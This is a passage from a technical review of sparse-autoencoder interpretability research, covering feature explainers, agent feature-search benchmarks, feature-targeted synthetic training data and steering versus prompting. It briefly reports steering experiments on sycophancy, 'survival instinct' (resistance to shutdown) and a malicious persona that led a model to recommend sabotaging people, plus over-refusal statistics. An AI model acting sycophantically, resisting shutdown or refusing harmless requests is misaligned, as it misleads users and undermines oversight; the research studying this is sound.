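An agent has to run new experiments for every feature. In *SAEExplainer*, He and colleagues instead used activations to train a model that writes a description without experiments. This explainer is a version of the language model that contains the feature. Its prompt is a fixed instruction with a placeholder word and no example texts. The program adds the feature's decoder direction to the explainer's internal state at the placeholder.

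The model from He and colleagues first learns to imitate Neuronpedia's descriptions. For one layer of Gemma 2 9B, this stage used 10,000 features. *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained a similar model on Neuronpedia descriptions alone, after filtering out poor ones, and scored it by how often it agreed with Neuronpedia. Under that scoring, repeating a wrong description raises the model's score. The second stage that He and colleagues added can correct such mistakes.

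In this stage, the explainer writes six candidate descriptions for each of another 5,000 features. A language model writes four texts from each candidate, and the candidate's score is the highest activation that any of them produces:

s(e) = max a(t), over the four texts t written from description e

Here a(t) is the feature's activation on the text t. Texts written from two descriptions of the same feature can differ widely in activation. For the Dart programming language feature mentioned earlier, the text from the explainer's description had an activation of 135.54, and the text from Neuronpedia's had an activation of 0. The explainer's text had an activation ratio of about 1.7 (135.54/80.589). It mentions the library dart:core, a file from the Flutter toolkit, the Zone class and an async Future in one sentence. All of these are in the explainer's description, and ordinary text would rarely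 contain so many of them at once.

For each feature, the program then pairs the highest-scoring description with a worse one, the best of those that score at least 15% lower. If the six scores are 100, 92, 80, 40, 5 and 0, it pairs the descriptions that scored 100 and 80. Using a fairly good description as the worse one makes the comparison harder, so the explainer has to learn finer distinctions. The program skips features for which no description produced a strong activation or all six scored about the same.

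Training on these pairs uses a standard method called direct preference optimization (DPO), which minimises

−log σ(β [log(π(better)/π₀(better)) − log(π(worse)/π₀(worse))])

Here π is the probability that the explainer assigns to a description, and π₀ is the probability it assigned before this round of training. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the explainer can move from its starting point. The quantity falls when the better description becomes more likely relative to the worse one.

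He and colleagues did this twice. The first round started from the explainer that imitates Neuronpedia. In the second, the improved explainer wrote six new candidates, usually for the same features, and the program scored them and selected new pairs. Because these candidates were better, the explainer could learn smaller differences from the pairs. Before the first round, the explainer described one feature as "HTML tags and their attributes", and after that round it described the feature as the opening tag of a table footnote. Neither description led to any successful sentences. After the second round, the explainer described the feature as the tags for superscript text, and every sentence succeeded.

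The table gives results for 300 unseen features in layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the first of the two layers tested. The last two columns show the percentage of descriptions that passed the paired input and output tests of Gur-Arieh and colleagues.

| Descriptions | Generative accuracy | Input test | Output test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia default (GPT-4o mini) | 21.03 | 62.67 | 62.67 |
| Neuronpedia with GPT-5 | 38.87 | 77.00 | 63.33 |
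| Neuronpedia with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40.00 | 71.33 | 63.33 |
| SAEExplainer | 46.13 | 77.33 | 71.00 |

SAEExplainer's generative accuracy was 25 points higher than the default descriptions', but descriptions Claude wrote from top examples were already 19 points higher. The 6-point gap between SAEExplainer and Claude is the better measure of what activation feedback adds, and it is impressive for a model with only 9 billion parameters. In the second layer, SAEExplainer again had the highest generative accuracy, 54.50 compared with 49.43 for Claude, although Claude's and GPT-5's descriptions did slightly better on the input test.

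### Lucky texts and lists of trigger words

The obvious weakness of this training method is that it rewards the maximum activation, so a description can score well because of one lucky text. Suppose a feature's highest recorded activation is 80, and four texts written from each of two descriptions give the following activations.

| Description | Activations | Maximum | Mean | Texts above 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
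| A | 80, 0, 0, 0 | 80 | 20 | 1 of 4 |
| B | 60, 55, 50, 45 | 60 | 52.5 | 4 of 4 |

B activates the feature more reliably, but A has the higher training score. Comparing six candidates makes luck even more likely to affect the choice. If all six are poor and each of their 24 texts has a one-in-five chance of activating the feature strongly, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8²⁴, or 99.5%.

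SAEExplainer learned more than how to get an occasional hit. The best check on this is generative accuracy, which He and colleagues calculated from ten sentences per description, so one lucky sentence adds only 10 percentage points. The input test is less helpful because one strong activation among five sentences can be enough to pass it. SAEExplainer had the highest generative accuracy in all six layers tested, two in each of three models. Its matching sentences also had the highest average activation in layer 20, at 28.72, compared with 26.22 for GPT-5's descriptions.

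Even so, a generative accuracy of 46.13 means that more than half of the sentences did not reach half the feature's maximum activation. Some of those failures may come from features with low sensitivity, which don't reliably activate even on suitable texts.

A second concern is that the training and evaluation texts are similar. Both consist of sentences of 15 to 30 words that a language model writes from the description. He and colleagues used different prompts for the two and evaluated only unseen features, so the explainer can't have just memorised good descriptions. It could still have learned to list words that a language model will copy into its sentences, whether or not those words describe the feature accurately.

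When He and colleagues increased the number of candidates per feature from two to ten, generative accuracy rose but the output test score fell. They conclude that optimising for the highest activation makes descriptions narrower. A list of trigger words can help someone design an input, but it may be a poor guide to how the feature affects the output.

SAEExplainer's average activation on non-matching sentences was only 0.47 in layer 20, but this doesn't establish that its descriptions are accurate. The prompt asked for sentences that had nothing to do with the description, so nearly any description would get a low value. DAFI's near misses are a harder test.

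In the human evaluation, three people each read descriptions of 50 features and chose which of two texts would activate each feature. One text activated it strongly, and the other had a similar meaning but didn't activate it. This test doesn't involve generating sentences from the descriptions. Guessing would give 25 correct answers per person on average.

| Descriptions | Average correct out of 50 |
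|---|---|
| Neuronpedia default | 31.00 |
| GPT | 37.33 |
| Claude | 40.67 |
| SAEExplainer | 43.67 |

The lead over the default descriptions is large enough to be convincing, but the lead over Claude's is three features out of 50, which could easily be chance.

None of these measures shows whether a description covers everything that activates a feature. Someone could read "Italian prepositional articles" and correctly pick a text containing "nella" without learning that "InThe" also activates the feature. Measuring recall, as Huang and colleagues did, would reveal the omission.

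### Finding a feature for a given concept

*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) reverses the task. An agent is given a concept, such as Portuguese or job postings, and must submit the one matching feature among 131,072 in an SAE for Gemma 2 9B. To search, the agent writes batches of up to 64 texts. For each batch, it can request either the most active features or the activations of particular candidates.

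In one search for a feature representing cats, Claude Opus 5 found a candidate that activated at 32.92 on a sentence about a cat asleep on a windowsill. It then tested phrases that contain the letters "cat" but aren't about cats. The candidate activated at 44.00 on "Copycat killer" and 24.54 on "Catalytic converter", so it was responding to the spelling. Claude Opus 5 instead chose a feature that activated at 30.96 on the cat sentence, 1.27 on "Copycat killer" and 0 on "Catalytic converter".

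Tan and colleagues scored the submitted features against an expert choice for each of 20 tasks. The rank score depends on how high the feature comes when all the features in the SAE are sorted by activation on texts that fit the concept:

rank score = 100 × 2r_expert / (r_agent + r_expert)

where r is the average position and 1 is the highest. The activation score measures how well the feature separates matching texts from others, from 0 for chance to 100 for perfect separation. The steering score measures how much adding the feature's direction brings the concept into the model's answers. The table shows the averages for some of the ten agents, each of which did every task three times.

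| Chosen by | Rank | Activation | Steering | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 100.00 | 98.92 | 57.75 | 85.56 |
| Kimi K3 | 74.30 | 92.91 | 30.26 | 65.82 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.35 | 91.89 | 28.99 | 65.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73.45 | 92.01 | 29.66 | 65.04 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51.65 | 90.03 | 30.16 | 57.28 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 46.92 | 83.36 | 20.54 | 50.27 |

The three best agents are too close together to rank. All of them found features that separate the texts almost as well as the expert's, but steering with those features was only about half as effective. The agents could measure activations during the search but could not test steering.

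Part of the expert's lead over the agents comes from how the benchmark works. The expert's rank score is 100 by definition. For most tasks, the experts had also checked their choices on the texts that Tan and colleagues later used for scoring, while the agents never saw those texts.

In the search for a Portuguese feature, GPT-5.6 Sol tested the expert's feature and found an activation of 20.96 on a Portuguese passage but 33.67 on an English passage about the Portuguese language. It submitted a different feature, which gave 7.04 on the Portuguese passage and 0 on the English one. This feature separated the scoring texts perfectly and scored slightly higher for steering, at 88.75 against 85.00. But its average position was about 643, compared with 13 for the expert's feature, so its rank score was 3.97 and its overall score was only 64.24, against 95.00 for the expert's feature. Sol's choice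 may well be better for someone who wants a feature that responds to Portuguese text and not to discussions of Portuguese.

Other low scores clearly came from the agents' own mistakes. In one of its Portuguese searches, Claude Opus 5 wrote sensible test sentences but submitted a feature that activated more strongly on the English translation (4.50) than on the Portuguese sentence (3.81). Steering with that feature produced no Portuguese. GLM-5.2, looking for a feature for clinical symptoms, measured an activation of 70.25 on a patient history that mentioned no symptoms, dismissed the result as negligible and submitted the feature.

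## Training data written to activate missing features

The designed inputs in the earlier sections affect a model only while it reads them. In *Less is Enough*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) instead used designed texts as training examples, so that their effect would last after training. They looked for features that the existing training data never activated, had a language model write texts to activate them, and trained models on those texts.

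### Feature Activation Coverage

The method compares the current training data with a reference collection of texts that represents the task. Li and colleagues define Feature Activation Coverage (FAC) as

FAC = (relevant features active in the training data) / (relevant features active in the reference collection)

A feature counts as active if at least one text activates it above a threshold. Suppose the reference collection activates 50 relevant features and the training data activates 40 of them. FAC is then 40/50, or 0.8, and ten features are missing. If new texts written to activate the missing features succeed for seven of them, FAC rises to 47/50, or 0.94.

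A small classifier shows why a missing feature might matter. Suppose it recognises recipes from two activations, h = (ingredient quantities, oven settings), by computing a score w·h. Each training text changes the weights by

change in w = η(y − p)h

where y is 1 for a recipe and 0 for anything else, p is the probability of "recipe" that the classifier currently predicts, and η is the step size. With w = (0, 0), p is 0.5. If η is 1, a recipe that only lists quantities, with h = (1, 0), changes w to (0.5, 0). A text that only mentions oven settings, with h = (0, 1), still gets a score of 0, so the classifier can't recognise it. Training on one such text would give the second weight a positive value too.

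In this way, training on a text that activates a feature can change how the model responds to that feature in new inputs. In a large model, later layers mix the feature with others, so a gap in the training data is rarely this clear-cut.

### From a missing feature to new texts

Li and colleagues trained an SAE with 65,536 features on layer 16 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. GPT-4o mini described each feature from the ten text spans that activated it most, then judged whether it was relevant to the task. When two people checked a sample of the features judged relevant, they agreed with 84–86% of the judgements, depending on the task. The rest of the method works as follows:

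1. List the relevant features that are active in the reference collection but not in the current data.
2. For each one, give a language model the description and some activating spans, and have it write several candidate texts.
3. Measure the feature's activation on each candidate, and pick the strongest and the weakest.
4. Show the language model this pair and ask for more texts.
5. Discard any new text that doesn't activate the feature above the threshold, and keep the highest-scoring ones.

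One of the features for instruction following responds to ingredient lists, and the text spans that activate it most include "1 red onion, sliced". For this feature, the language model wrote a request for five vegetarian recipes from around the world and an answer to it. Another feature responds to advice to consult a professional, and a third responds to phrases that introduce sample code.

The pair helps because a description doesn't specify which details matter. If "2 onions, 3 cloves of garlic" activates the recipe feature strongly and "fry the onions with the garlic" activates it weakly, both fit the description "cooking ingredients", but comparing them suggests that the quantities matter. The description stays the same, whereas in SAGE and DAFI an agent rewrites it. The pair can mislead if the two texts differ in an irrelevant way, such as length. If a feature has low sensitivity, perhaps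 none of the candidates will activate it, and then the pair contains no useful information.

To test the pair's effect, the team compared the full method with a one-step version that leaves out the pair when asking for texts. The table gives the share of missing features that at least one new text activated, with an activation threshold of zero.

| Task | Missing features | One step | With the pair |
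|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity detection | 214 | 69.6% | 81.8% |
| Reward modelling | 312 | 76.6% | 87.8% |
| Instruction following | 2,004 | 85.2% | 91.4% |
| Steering, sycophancy | 5 | 60.0% | 80.0% |
| Steering, survival instinct | 7 | 42.9% | 71.4% |

The paper calls these percentages FAC, but they seem to cover only the features missing from the original data, since they match whole numbers of those features (81.8% is 175 of 214).

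The pair clearly helps in the three larger tasks, but in the steering tasks the difference is only one or two features. Many activations were weak, however. With a threshold of 2, coverage for toxicity detection was 31.8% for the one-step version and 40.7% with the pair. The paper doesn't say whether the one-step version had as many attempts per feature.

### What the error bound assumes

Li and colleagues support the method with an upper bound on the difference between a model's average error on the real task and its average error on the synthetic training texts. The bound is the sum of two terms. The first measures how much the synthetic texts differ from the task's texts as a whole. The second measures how far the error on a limited number of synthetic texts may be from the error on all the texts the generator could write. Covering missing features is supposed to reduce the first term,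 and the contrastive pairs are supposed to reduce the second.

The bound's first term assumes that the error on any one text never exceeds a fixed maximum. This assumption often fails for language models, so the second term uses a weaker one, that very large errors are rare. The bound also assumes that the synthetic texts are drawn independently from one distribution, which isn't true here because the algorithm picks the highest-scoring texts for each feature.

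Even if all the assumptions held, the bound would not prove that the algorithm improves a model, because a model that does equally badly on the task and on the synthetic texts has no gap. Covering every feature doesn't make the two sets of texts similar, either. A feature that is active in 30% of the task's texts but in only one of 2,000 synthetic texts still counts as covered. Texts with the same active features can also differ in ways the algorithm doesn't directly control.

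The argument for the second term wrongly claims that requiring more features to be active can only lower the entropy of the synthetic texts, which measures how unpredictable they are. Suppose a generator writes the same sentence 90% of the time, with the feature inactive, and otherwise picks at random from 100 sentences that activate it. The entropy of its output is about 1.1 bits, but it rises to about 6.6 bits if the algorithm keeps only the texts that activate the feature. The proof averages over texts with and without the feature, whereas the algorithm keeps only those with it, so the case for the method has to come from the experiments.

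### Results on four tasks

Toxicity detection means recognising user messages with harmful intent. The team measured it by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which is high when a classifier finds most of the toxic messages with few false alarms. About 7% of the test messages were toxic, so random guessing would score about 7. Reward modelling means predicting which of two answers people prefer. For instruction following, the team used AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 Turbo compares the model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's own. The length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers.

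For behaviour steering, according to the training details, the team used the synthetic examples to compute a steering direction from pairs of opposite answers. The score is the model's accuracy with the direction added minus its accuracy with it subtracted, so a higher score means more control. The two tests measured control over sycophancy and "survival instinct", meaning resistance to being shut down.

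The table compares the new method with the strongest of seven other ways of generating data, all of which produced the same number of examples. SynAlign tries to match the distribution of real examples, Magpie gets a chat model to invent user requests without giving it any example requests, and SAO has a model create its own training data.

| Task | New examples | Baseline | Strongest rival | New method |
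|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity detection (AUPRC) | 200 | 38.97 | 58.83 (SynAlign) | 62.60 |
| Reward modelling (accuracy) | 300 | 62.90 | 72.75 (Magpie) | 76.22 |
| Steering, sycophancy | 3 | 16.67 | 21.33 (SynAlign) | 40.67 |
| Steering, survival instinct | 3 | −2.00 | 23.33 (SAO) | 40.00 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (length-controlled win rate) | 2,000 | 1.80 | 11.26 (SynAlign) | 20.27 |

The new method came first on every task, but its lead in toxicity detection is small compared with the variation between runs (a standard deviation of about 4 for both methods). Each steering score is based on three examples, and the baseline for sycophancy had a standard deviation of 38.

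The result that looks most impressive is on AlpacaEval, where Li and colleagues report a win rate comparable to that of Magpie's full dataset of 300,000 examples. But two choices may have helped the method on this benchmark whatever features it targeted. GPT-4o mini selected the relevant features using a guideline that mentioned AlpacaEval's preference for direct answers. The prompt for writing the training answers also asked for headings, bullet points and fewer than 600 words, which the judge may favour.

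### Two scores for the same model

For toxicity detection with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the paper reports a score of 62.60 in one table and 49.12 in another. The team got the higher score by training with LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to the model's layers, and the lower one by freezing the model and training only the final classifier.

Both tables list the same baseline, 38.97 with a standard deviation of 2.74. Two training methods are very unlikely to give exactly the same mean and spread, so one table probably reuses the other's baseline. If 38.97 comes from training only the classifier, part of the 23.63-point improvement is due to LoRA rather than the new texts.

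The comparison with rival methods avoids this problem because the team reports the rivals' results separately for each training method. When the team trained only the classifier, the new method scored 49.12 and the best rival scored 45.43. This lead is about as large as the one with LoRA, but it is more convincing because the standard deviations were below 1.

Even this lead may depend on which model generated the texts. When GPT-4o mini generated them instead of Llama, at the same sampling temperature, the score was 44.90, slightly below the best rival method's. The paper doesn't report whether the rival methods also used Llama as their generator.

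### Activating features or covering topics

Each feature description also names a topic, so someone could ask a language model for training texts about recipes, sample code and professional advice without measuring any activations. If those texts worked as well as texts checked for activation, the SAE would still have supplied a useful list of topics, but checking the activations would add nothing.

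The direct test would be to train one model on the one-step texts and another on the same number of texts from the full method, using the same descriptions for both. Li and colleagues generated both kinds of text but compared only their coverage, not models trained on them.

The other experiments change the topics and the activations together. The toxicity score rose from 45.60 to 46.62 to 49.12 as the texts covered 30%, 60% and 100% of the missing features. The score also rose with coverage when the total was fixed at 200 texts, so the improvement wasn't just due to more data, but each additional feature also added a topic.

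Another comparison used randomly chosen features instead of the missing ones and reached an AUPRC of 50.61, compared with 62.60 for the full method. A version that used no SAE and instead covered clusters of similar texts reached 45.57. Random features mostly concern topics unrelated to toxicity, so the topics alone could explain their lower score.

That comparison may also be unfair. The 62.60 comes from LoRA, but the paper's default for such comparisons is to train only the classifier, and the paper doesn't specify the method for the other two scores. If those two scores follow the default, the comparable score for the full method is 49.12, slightly below the score for random features.

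The team also replaced 20% of the feature descriptions with descriptions of other features. Coverage fell from 175 missing features to 151, and AUPRC fell from 62.60 to 58.85. A wrong description changes both what the text is about and whether it activates the feature, so this test doesn't distinguish between the two explanations either.

The best evidence that activation matters comes from varying the threshold. Raising it from 1 to 2 hardly changed the number of missing features but increased AUPRC. The topics were presumably much the same, while the texts that passed the stricter threshold activated their features more strongly. However, those texts may also have been clearer examples of their topics. At a threshold of 4, too few features remained and performance fell.

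Changing the SAE made little difference to AUPRC, which was 59.74 with 16,384 features and 62.67 with 131,072. The main point of *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) is that SAEs that perform similarly can still learn different features, so another SAE might produce a different list of missing features. The similar scores suggest that the method doesn't depend on one exact list, which is easier to explain if much of the method's benefit comes from covering the right topics.

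### Other models, mathematics and coding

Li and colleagues also trained models from two other families on the texts Llama had written for its own missing features. In the results below, the first column shows AUPRC for toxicity detection when only the classifier was trained. The second shows accuracy on GSM8K, a set of math word problems, and the third shows the share of LiveCodeBench programming problems the model solved on its first attempt.

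| Model | Toxicity detection | GSM8K | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 38.97 → 49.12 | 83.78 → 84.53 | 12.21 → 12.21 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 27.66 → 47.23 | 60.73 → 62.24 | 6.87 → 8.40 |
| Qwen2 7B Instruct | 51.44 → 68.20 | 85.29 → 85.60 | 10.69 → 11.45 |

The large improvements in toxicity detection show that the texts are useful beyond the model they were written for. The scores don't establish the team's conclusion that the three families share a feature space. Good training examples can help many models whether or not those models share features, and the paper doesn't report whether the texts activated matching features in Mistral or Qwen2.

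The team also varied which model supplied the features. When they trained Qwen2, using Llama's features led to scores 1.60 to 5.13 points higher than using Qwen2's own. Llama's features may have produced a better list of topics, or descriptions that were easier to write examples for. That explanation fits the result better than the idea that the benefit came mainly from filling gaps in the trained model's own features, since Qwen2's features should then have worked best.

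The improvements in mathematics and coding are very small. The LiveCodeBench percentages are consistent with a set of 131 problems, which would mean that the three models solved zero, two and one more problems after training. Li and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that reasoning depends on features spread over several layers, which an SAE on one layer can't capture. Another possibility is that the models had already seen plenty of texts on the relevant topics and needed practice at long calculations.

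The team repeated the method and found 113 features that were still missing after the first round. New texts activated 63.72% of them, and further training raised AUPRC from 61.08 to 64.18. It's hard to tell how much of this increase came from the choice of features without a comparison model trained on the same amount of other new data.

### Later work on choosing training data

*Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026), the closest follow-up, used a similar method for safety training. The team looked for safety-related features that its existing examples didn't activate, wrote prompts from the features' descriptions, and kept only prompts that activated the intended feature. These prompts covered 99.74% of the target features. The team then trained Qwen3-8B on general instructions and 8,000 safety examples. Half of the safety examples were synthetic in two of the three versions below. The middle columns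 give the percentage of harmful requests that the model answered and the percentage of harmless requests that it refused.

| Safety examples | Harmful, answered | Harmless, refused | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 real | 22.0 | 34.5 | 71.75 |
| 4,000 real, 4,000 random synthetic | 20.0 | 36.0 | 72.00 |
| 4,000 real, 4,000 written for features | 24.0 | 20.5 | 77.75 |

The higher accuracy comes entirely from fewer unnecessary refusals. The model trained on texts written for features answered more harmful requests than either of the other models. The comparison still supports choosing examples by their features over writing random ones about safety, at least for overall accuracy. But like the experiments by Li and colleagues, it didn't include a model trained on texts written from the same descriptions without an activation check. The Qwen Team cautions that high coverage doesn't guarantee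 better behaviour.

Other researchers use features to select existing texts instead of writing new ones. In *H-MSAE*, Cui, Cui and colleagues (2026) chose 50,000 of 939,000 training conversations to cover many SAE features. With Qwen3-8B, the average score was 0.98 points higher than with MIG, a method that relies on topic tags written by a language model. This is the closest to a direct comparison of features and topics, and it suggests that features have only a small advantage. Even that advantage could come from *H-MSAE*'s control over the length of the conversations it selects. The time saving is clearer, as *H-MSAE* took about a fifth as long as MIG because no model had to tag every conversation.

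Swift and Psounis (2026), in *Follow the Features*, selected 100 texts by how strongly they activated the most prominent features in a dataset, rather than looking for missing features. They compared this method with two that don't use SAEs, GRAPE and S2L, using a score that combined two benchmarks. With Llama 3.1 8B, their method scored 1.83, ahead of S2L (1.07) and GRAPE (0.55). With Qwen3 8B, it scored 20.51, behind GRAPE (22.61) and S2L (21.73) but ahead of random texts (18.55). Selecting texts by strong activation therefore did not consistently outperform methods that ignore features.

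A text can also activate the right feature and still be a poor training example. For the sample-code feature, Li and colleagues give a reward-modelling example in which a user asks how to join two strings in JavaScript. The preferred answer uses the plus operator and the rejected one uses the concat method. The generation prompt had asked for a rejected answer with a specific flaw, but Li and colleagues acknowledge that both answers are correct, so training on this pair teaches the model a preference about style. *Training-Aware Target Coverage for Synthetic Data Selection* (2026) addresses this problem by estimating how training on each complete example, including its answer, would affect performance on the task. It ranks the examples by that estimate, then selects among them for coverage.

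## Activating a feature by prompt compared with setting it directly

Setting a feature directly, or clamping it, takes a few lines of code, while finding a text that activates it can take thousands of attempts. Researchers therefore often clamp a feature to find out what it does, but a prompt that activates the feature may not have the same effect. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) argue in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that no prompt can have exactly the same effect inside the model, because steering creates internal states that no text produces.

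### Different prompts give different states

Their argument builds on a theorem by Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*. A model's state is the full list of activations at one token in one layer. According to the theorem, two different prompts lead to different states at their last token, with probability one over the random parameters from which training starts.

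A model with a single parameter θ illustrates the proof. Suppose the state is θ for the prompt "cat" and θ² for "dog". The squared distance between them is

h(θ) = (θ − θ²)²

which is zero only if θ is 0 or 1. A θ drawn at random from a continuous range has zero probability of being exactly 0 or 1. A real model has far more parameters, but h is still a "real-analytic" function of them, a very smooth kind that is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. For any two prompts, Nikolaou and colleagues construct one setting of the parameters that separates them, so h isn't zero everywhere. They also prove that gradient descent can't squeeze a region with volume into a set without any, so the result still holds after training.

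They then compared the states of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no two identical. The closest pair in Llama 3.1 8B was 0.001 apart in the first layer and 0.620 in the last. Their program SipIt can recover a prompt from its states. It tries tokens at each position until one reproduces the recorded state, using gradients to decide which to try first. It recovered all 100 test prompts in GPT-2 Small exactly.

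### Why steering almost surely misses every prompt

A model has a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length, so the number of possible prompts is finite and the states they can produce are isolated points. Steering adds a vector to one of these states. The result matches a state that another prompt can produce only if the vector exactly equals the difference between the two states.

The feature from the start of this reference, with weights (0.6, 0.8) and a bias of −1, illustrates this in two dimensions. Suppose a model has only three possible prompts, and steering adds (1.2, 1.6), twice the feature's direction, to the state of prompt A.

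| | State | Feature's activation | Distance from steered state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 2.00 |
| Prompt A, steered | (1.7, 2.1) | 1.70 | 0 |
| Prompt B | (1.6, 2.2) | 1.72 | 0.14 |
| Prompt C | (4.5, 0) | 1.70 | 3.50 |

Only the vector (1.1, 1.7) would move prompt A's state exactly onto B's, and only (4, −0.5) would move it exactly onto C's. A vector drawn at random from the plane has zero probability of being either, and the same holds for any countable number of prompts.

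Steering vectors used in practice aren't random. Researchers often compute them as the difference between a model's average activations on two sets of prompts, so the vectors depend on the same parameters as the states do. Mishra and colleagues apply the argument about h to the distance between a steered state and a prompt's state, and prove that a state steered with such a vector almost surely doesn't match any prompt's state either. They also prove that if a vector is chosen to match another prompt's state at one token, the states almost surely differ again at the next token.

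The theorems cover adding one fixed vector at every token, so they don't strictly apply to clamping, which adds a different amount at each token. The intuition about isolated points in a large space still applies to clamping.

### Attempts to turn steered states back into prompts

Mishra and colleagues tested three small chat models, Llama 3.2 1B, Qwen 2.5 0.5B and Gemma 3 1B. One of their steering vectors was a persona vector, which makes a model answer in the style of a certain character, here a malicious one. They recorded the states for ten prompts with and without the vector and ran SipIt on both sets.

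SipIt recovered the prompts from the normal states, where the distance to the correct token's state was close to zero. With the steered states, it failed at the first token every time, because every token in the vocabulary gave a state far from the steered one. When the team made SipIt pick the nearest token anyway, it usually rebuilt the original prompt, which can produce quite different behaviour without steering. For example, when one prompt asked how to get ahead quickly in a career, the steered model recommended sabotaging other people. SipIt rebuilt that prompt exactly, but without steering the model gave ordinary advice about setting goals and building a network.

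SipIt searches only prompts that line up with the original token by token. To try longer prompts, the team put up to 64 examples of steered behaviour before the question, this time using a different steering vector. In Llama, the distance from the steered states grew as the team added examples. In the other two models, it rose only slightly. Yet with 32 or 64 examples, Llama often behaved as the steered model did.

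That experiment is weak evidence about the steering direction. A long series of examples also changes the state in ways unrelated to the behaviour, and these changes add to the distance. Measuring how far the examples moved the state along the steering vector would have been more informative.

### What exact equality leaves open

The theorems rule out only an exact match of the whole state, and a designer usually needs much less. In the table above, prompt B's state is so close to the steered one that later layers might well produce much the same output from both. Prompt C's state is far from the steered one but gives the feature the same activation. In a real model, matching even one activation exactly would be a coincidence. But a designer only has to get the activation close to a value or above a threshold, which gradient searches can often do.

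Whether any prompt can closely match a particular steered state as a whole depends on how the states that prompts produce are distributed, a question that Mishra and colleagues leave for future work. Counting prompts doesn't settle it. In a space with 1,000 dimensions, dividing each coordinate into a low and a high half gives 2¹⁰⁰⁰ regions, or about 10³⁰¹. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows far fewer prompts than that at a length of 12 tokens (about 10⁵⁶), but far more at 1,000 tokens (about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹).

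Different states can also produce the same output. A model rescales its final state before computing the logits, so the states (1, 2) and (2, 4) give practically the same next-token probabilities. When Mishra and colleagues showed Llama a steered answer and told it to copy the text, it did so word for word, but its internal states still didn't match the steered ones. Their statement that no real prompt exhibits the steered behaviour therefore goes beyond what they proved. They also draw a sounder, practical conclusion that successfully steering a model is not by itself evidence that a user could get the same behaviour with a prompt.

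The proofs also assume unlimited numerical precision. A computer stores each activation in a fixed number of bits, so a steered state could exactly match a prompt's state. Such matches seem very rare. Nikolaou and colleagues found no identical states in models whose weights they had rounded to 4 or 8 bits, and Mishra and colleagues got similar results with a 4-bit version of Llama.

Finite precision matters more for deciding what counts as a match. Processing the same prompt in a different batch can slightly change its state, so any useful comparison needs some tolerance. Mishra and colleagues therefore accepted a token if its state was about ten times closer to the target than the next best one.

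Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, use a sensible reference point, the distance between prompts that ask for the same behaviour in different words. They measure how much a prompt changes the state at each token, and how closely steering reproduces that change:

relative error = ‖change from prompt − change from steering‖ / ‖change from prompt‖

An error of 0 means steering and prompting change the model's state identically, and an error of 1 means steering gets no closer to the prompted state than doing nothing. Heyman and Vandeputte measured this error for prompts that make Llama 3.2 3B sycophantic. Adding a constant vector in one layer gave an error above 1 in that layer but below 1 in later layers. The mismatch arises partly because the prompt changes some tokens strongly and others hardly at all, while the vector changes them all equally.

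They then trained a steering method to imitate the prompt, with a separate strength for each token in every layer. From layer 10 onwards, steering produced states closer to the original prompt's than equivalent prompts did. Steering can therefore come very close to the effect of a prompt. Finding a prompt that imitates steering is harder, because a program can't adjust a prompt in tiny steps. The result doesn't show that every clamped feature has a prompt that imitates it equally closely.

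### One feature, activated both ways

*Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (He, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct comparison, in which the same feature is activated by prompt and by setting it directly. The researchers looked for SAE features whose activation changed most when a prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning instead of a direct answer. They then kept the direct-answer prompt and raised one of these features only while the model produced its first token. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K math problems and average answer length in tokens.

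| Model | Direct prompt | Direct prompt, feature raised | Step-by-step prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.5% (17) | 73.3% (83) | 79.3% (234) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 46.7% (12) | 88.8% (53) | 96.1% (268) |
| Gemma 3 12B | 18.2% (5) | 70.9% (101) | 92.7% (181) |

Raising the feature directly gave most of the improvement in accuracy that the step-by-step prompt did, but the answers were much shorter. Other prompts, such as one that told Llama 3.1 8B to "think", activated the feature at least as strongly as the step-by-step prompt, but accuracy was about the same.

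To test whether the step-by-step prompt depends on such features, the team suppressed 25 of them in Qwen3-4B while using that prompt. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 61.1% to 12.1%. Some of that drop may come from unfinished answers, because answers were longer on average with the features suppressed and the test seems to have cut them off at about 512 tokens. But accuracy also fell from 98.8% to 62.8% on a logic task where suppression made answers shorter. This is good evidence that the prompt works partly through these features, although suppressing 25 features at once may also impair the model more generally.

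He, Xiong and colleagues chose which features to raise based partly on the features' effect on accuracy. Their results show that a prompt and direct intervention can have similar effects, but not how often this happens with arbitrary features.

### Features that track inputs and features that drive outputs

Arad and colleagues studied 100 randomly chosen SAE features from each layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They gave each feature two scores, both based on the 20 tokens that vocabulary projection ranks highest for it. The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that are on this list. For the output score, they amplified the feature while the model read "In my experience," and checked how likely the listed tokens became:

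output score = P(amplified) − P(normal), where P = (1 − r/V)p

Here p is the probability of whichever listed token the model ranks highest, r is that token's rank, and V is the vocabulary size. If amplification raises the token's probability from a negligible value to 0.8 and makes it the top-ranked token, the score is about 0.8.

One feature in layer 8 activates on "primary" and has an input score of 0.82, but its output score is only 0.000005. Amplifying it moderately had no relevant effect on the text, while amplifying it strongly made the model write "school" repeatedly, as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22 has an input score of 0 but an output score of 0.81. Amplifying it by the right amount produced a sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

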